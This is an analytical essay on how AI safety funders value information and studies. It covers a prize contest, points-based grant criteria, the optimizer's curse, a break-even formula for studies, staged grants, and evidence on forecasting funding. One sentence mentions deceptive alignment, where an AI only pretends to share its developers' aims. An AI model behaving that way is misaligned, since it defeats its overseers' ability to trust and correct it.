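This contest rewarded useful arguments instead of measured changes in probability. The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and they liked some entries for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected. Judging this way avoids paying only for persuasion, but it makes the benefit harder to value. The announcement does not report how far any essay moved the funder's probabilities or which grants changed as a result. Applying the Rethink Priorities model of research that influences funders would require knowing how much money moved and the value of both its original and new uses.

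Several of the winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous, or further off, than many safety researchers believed. One put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' aims, below 1% by default. The funder's commitments to AI safety and related work nevertheless doubled between 2024 and 2025. The essays may have affected which projects it chose, and AI progress gave it other reasons to spend more. To find out how the $300,000 contest affected its grants, the funder would have had to record beforehand which grants it expected to make, then compare them with the grants it made afterwards.

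## Are rough estimates worth making?

AI safety funders make most of their grants on judgement, and some applicants want them to be more formal. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that had just closed for lack of money, argued for this on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. CAIP's head criticized the five largest institutional funders for assessing grants subjectively and proposed written criteria with a fixed number of points for each.

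Much of the evidence came from the rejections CAIP received. Open Philanthropy wrote that CAIP did not clear its "especially high bar" for advocacy groups and that it had doubts about CAIP's political skills, but it gave no scores. Longview replied that it had found more promising opportunities, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. CAIP's head also looked up the careers of the five funders' AI safety staff and found nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation.

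The model for reform was a points system for homelessness services. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored results that couldn't be counted, and the scores were public. CAIP's head estimated that Open Philanthropy could run something similar for about $600,000 a year, roughly half a percent of its AI governance grants.

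Rejection letters are weak evidence of how a funder decides, because the funder may have considered far more than it tells the applicant. But the grantmakers who replied mostly defended deciding informally. One feared that advocacy groups scored on meetings with Congress would schedule hundreds of useless ones. That is a reason to score the quality of meetings too, rather than to have no criteria. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund has formal criteria, which the homelessness example contradicts. The manager added that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles.

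The most serious reply came from a grantmaker who had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The grantmaker later decided that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement. AI safety funders have no outcome to count that is comparable to the beds a housing agency has filled after a year.

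A funder can use formal criteria without VOI calculations, and vice versa. Coefficient Giving published criteria for a recent call for AI forecasting tools, including the team's experience and evidence that decision-makers wanted the tool, without calculating what any study would be worth. A points system ranks applicants on what the funder knows today, whereas VOI depends on how new information might change the ranking. Points can identify close calls, as the ARM Fund's average scores do, but the funder still needs probabilities and stakes to value an investigation.

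### Why not take the numbers literally?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known objection to relying on explicit estimates. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates literally* summarizes his view. He thinks any method that uses only rough estimates and gives no preference to better-grounded ones is flawed. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses a closely related problem. A funder that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too high.

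The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar grants, and to pull the shakiest ones furthest. If both the grants and the errors follow normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

m + (e − m) × s² / (s² + u²)

where m is the average value of a grant, e is the estimate, s is the standard deviation of true values across grants, and u is the standard error of the estimate.

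Suppose safety grants do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An analyst estimates that grant A does 10 units per dollar, with a standard error of 5, and that grant B does 2, with a standard error of 0.5. The analyst then adjusts both estimates toward the average, moving the less certain one further. After the adjustment, A is worth 1.09 units per dollar and B is worth 1.5. The funder should therefore choose B, even though the original estimate for A was higher. Learning A's true value before choosing would be worth about 0.06 units per dollar, or 4% of B's expected value.

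If the standard deviation across grants were 5 instead of 0.5, A would be worth 5.5 units and B just under 2. The adjustment therefore depends on how much grants vary, which nobody has measured for AI safety. Funders who expect a few huge successes to make up for many failures believe the variation is large. Coverage Critic reports that Muehlhauser once called the adjustment "straightforward", but that Karnofsky acknowledged serious difficulties in making it formally. Karnofsky's view seems right for AI safety.

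In a follow-up post, GiveWell suggested that donors could set a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness, then choose among the qualifying options by strength of evidence. This approach suits malaria nets better than exploratory safety research, which rarely has strong evidence in advance.

Estimates can also omit what matters most. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* warns that models can overvalue whatever is easy to measure and undervalue basic research or policy change. Coefficient has developed its methods most fully for global health, and it may skip the full analysis for grants that are very small or hard to model.

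Estimates also take staff time. At the earlier figure of $130,000 for a grantmaker's week, an hour costs about $3,000. An hour's calculation is therefore worth making if it has more than about a 1 in 300 chance of stopping a useless $1 million study. A month spent modelling the whole field would cost over $500,000 and is much harder to justify.

### Wrong by half and still useful

Open Philanthropy has published an estimate, which it later revised, of the return on funding a trial of a cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. It originally assumed that the drug had a 40% chance of success and that the grant would speed up its adoption by one year. These assumptions gave a return of about 3,000x, against a funding bar of about 2,000x. More than a year later, staff preferred a 30% chance and a three-year speed-up, but thought widespread adoption would take ten years longer.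 If tuberculosis cases keep falling by 2% a year, as the original estimate assumed, the three changes raise the return to about 5,700x.

The first estimate was barely half the second, but both support the grant. Staff could also see which assumptions they had changed, which is much harder when they have only an overall impression that a grant looks good.

A rough estimate can show that further research would not change a decision. Open Philanthropy calculated a return of about 6,500x for developing a cheap way to detect lead in paint. Replacing any one best guess with the pessimistic end of its range still left the return above 2,000x. If those ranges are right, studying any single input could not have changed the decision to make the grant.

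However, the return falls to about 650x if these inputs are all at the pessimistic ends of their ranges: the chance of validating the method, its adoption by governments, its effects on licensed and on unlicensed paint makers, and the share of credit due to its developers. A study that tested several of these together could therefore have changed the decision.

### A break-even test

An AI safety funder without a funding bar can work backwards from the price of a study. Suppose a $1 million study might lead it to redirect $50 million to grants that do 20% more good per dollar. Redirecting the money would be worth as much as another $10 million of ordinary grants. The study therefore pays if the chance of redirection exceeds $1 million / $10 million, or 10%. In general,

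break-even chance = cost of study / (money redirected × proportional improvement)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of redirection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The study also takes four weeks of a grantmaker's time | 15% |
| One redirection in five is a mistake and makes the money do 20% less good | 17% |
| The new grants are only 5% better | 40% |
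| Only $10 million could move | 50% |
| Only $4 million could move | The study can't pay |

The test measures both the cost and the gain in units of ordinary safety grants, so the dollar value of a catastrophe cancels out and doesn't need to be estimated.

All four obstacles still affect the inputs to a rough estimate, though. The 20% figure replaces an outcome model. A funder can guess it reasonably when comparing two ways to monitor AI agents, but guessing it for a move from research to lobbying requires a view on how each reduces risk. If ordinary grants do no good, or do harm, "20% better" is meaningless.

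People will also disagree about whether the chance of redirection is above 10%, so the funder can ask concerned and sceptical advisers separately. If the concerned advisers say 30% and the sceptical ones say 12%, both estimates support the study, provided the two groups agree on the 20%. If the sceptics say 3%, or think the new grants would be worse, the funder can use the test to identify the disagreement but not to resolve it.

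The $50 million must be money that could still be redirected when the result arrives. A funder that has already committed it to three-year grants should enter a much smaller figure. Writing down a rule in advance, as described earlier, makes the figure more credible.

If the $50 million belongs to several funders, there may be no single probability that it will be redirected. The test is then whether the expected amount redirected exceeds $5 million, which is equal to a 10% chance of moving $50 million or a 50% chance of moving $10 million. The analyst still has to subtract the effect of other donors filling the gaps, and assume a smaller improvement if the better projects would run out of good uses for the money.

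### Ruling studies out and paying in stages

The last row of the table gives a simple test for screening studies. Even if the study were certain to redirect the $4 million, the gain would be only $800,000, which is less than the study costs. EVPI gives a similar limit when the funder can list its options and assign probabilities. Both limits can only rule studies out, and neither is reliable for exploratory research, which might reveal an option the funder hadn't listed.

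A funder can instead get information by paying for a project in stages. The tuberculosis trial cost $320,000, out of about $7 million for all the research and rollout. Open Philanthropy divided the expected benefit by the full $7 million, as if funders would spend all of it whatever the trial found. Suppose the trial has a 50% chance of a good result, funders would stop after a bad one, and the overall chance of success is still 40%. The expected cost then falls to about $3.7 million, and the return rises from about 3,100x to 5,900x.

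Staging can also make a poor grant worthwhile. Suppose a safety project costs $5 million and has a 40% chance of doing as much good as $10 million of ordinary grants, but otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is $4 million, so a funder that had to pay everything at once would refuse. If spending the first $1 million showed for certain whether the project would work, the funder could pay the other $4 million only if it would, for an expected gain of $1.4 million.

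The benefit of staging a grant depends on learning something reliable early. If the first stage gave the right answer only 70% of the time, the staged grant would lose about $40,000 on average. Staging also makes it harder for a grantee to hire, and the funder still has to work out which early result to look for. For a project meant to influence a law five years from now, there may be no good early sign.

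### Has forecasting money changed decisions?

Philanthropists have funded forecasting partly because better predictions should lead to better decisions. In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold disputed this reasoning in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The forecaster estimated that effective altruist funders had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and saw very little evidence that it had improved decisions. Farm animal campaigners, by contrast, could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. Accepting a high risk of failure might have justified the first forecasting grants, but funders who accept that risk also have to stop funding work that doesn't succeed.

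The total is rough. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, objected that it had not received the millions of dollars attributed to it, and the critic agreed to correct the post.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute and a leader of its 2023 project on AI risk, wrote in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"* that the institute had informed AI companies' policies for handling more capable models and advised senior US national security officials, but could not share most details. The institute has shown case studies to its funders in confidence. The funders may therefore have better evidence than the public, though they also have a stake in the success of their past grants.

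Rosenberg's clearest public example is Coefficient Giving's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament had predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and progress on those benchmarks had little bearing on disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient told the institute that these findings influenced the call, and cited the tournament when announcing it.

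The tournament's influence on the funding call is documented, but nobody has published the figures needed to value it. Suppose the call moved $20 million to grants 20% better than the alternative, and the tournament made the call 25 percentage points more likely. The tournament's contribution would then be worth as much as $1 million of the alternative grants. The contribution would be worth nothing if Coefficient would have launched the call anyway.

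Other examples are less certain. One commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* thought that pessimistic research on cultured meat had plausibly improved how millions of dollars were spent, by directing money to alternatives such as cage-free campaigns. Another doubted that the research had moved people in the right direction. The Swift Centre reported advising AI companies and a British minister's team. Most of its income comes from such projects, which suggests that clients find the forecasts useful, but not that the forecasts improved their decisions.

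Some forecasts were never meant to inform a particular decision. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, an organiser of an annual survey of AI predictions said the survey was meant to show how fast AI was moving compared with expectations and to identify who predicted well. The organiser thought it was borderline whether to run the 2026 survey, even though setting it up took only 18 hours of their own time.

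More precise forecasts may have little value for decisions. An employee of Founders Pledge, which has funded forecasting, knew of no important institution that could usefully respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. Coefficient similarly wrote in its call for forecasting tools that even a rise from 45% to 60% in a candidate's chance of winning an election would have no clear policy implications for most people. The Founders Pledge employee saw more promise in the process of forecasting, which makes an organisation ask clear questions and bring its disagreements into the open.

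Rosenberg shares some of these concerns, and in the same reply called the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress underwhelming and said that fitting forecasts to decision-makers' needs remains a challenge. But with billions of dollars going to AI policy, Rosenberg thinks a very small fraction is worth spending on clearer predictions.

Coefficient's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on the critic's post. To break even at a 20% improvement, the forecasts it funded would have to redirect about $80 million in expectation, or 4.5% of what the seven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expect to give in 2026. That seems achievable, especially if companies and governments also use the forecasts. Forecasts funded by the critic's $100 million would have had to redirect about $500 million, nearly as much as those seven funders gave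 in 2025. The $100 million was spread over many years and several causes, but redirecting that much money should have left more public evidence than one call for proposals.

Coefficient Giving announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its forecasting fund, which became inactive on March 30. It still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for transformative AI, where forecasting projects now compete with other AI safety projects for money. Funding for estimation tools has also become scarce. In a discussion of *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, which is about a small group that works on such tools, one participant wrote that most funders in effective altruism now focus on areas such as technical AI safety.

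A randomised trial may provide better evidence. In a comment on the critic's post, a researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, wrote that they were planning a trial on how forecasts affect decisions. If the trial records how much money moves and what that money would otherwise have funded, its data could replace two of the guesses in the break-even test.
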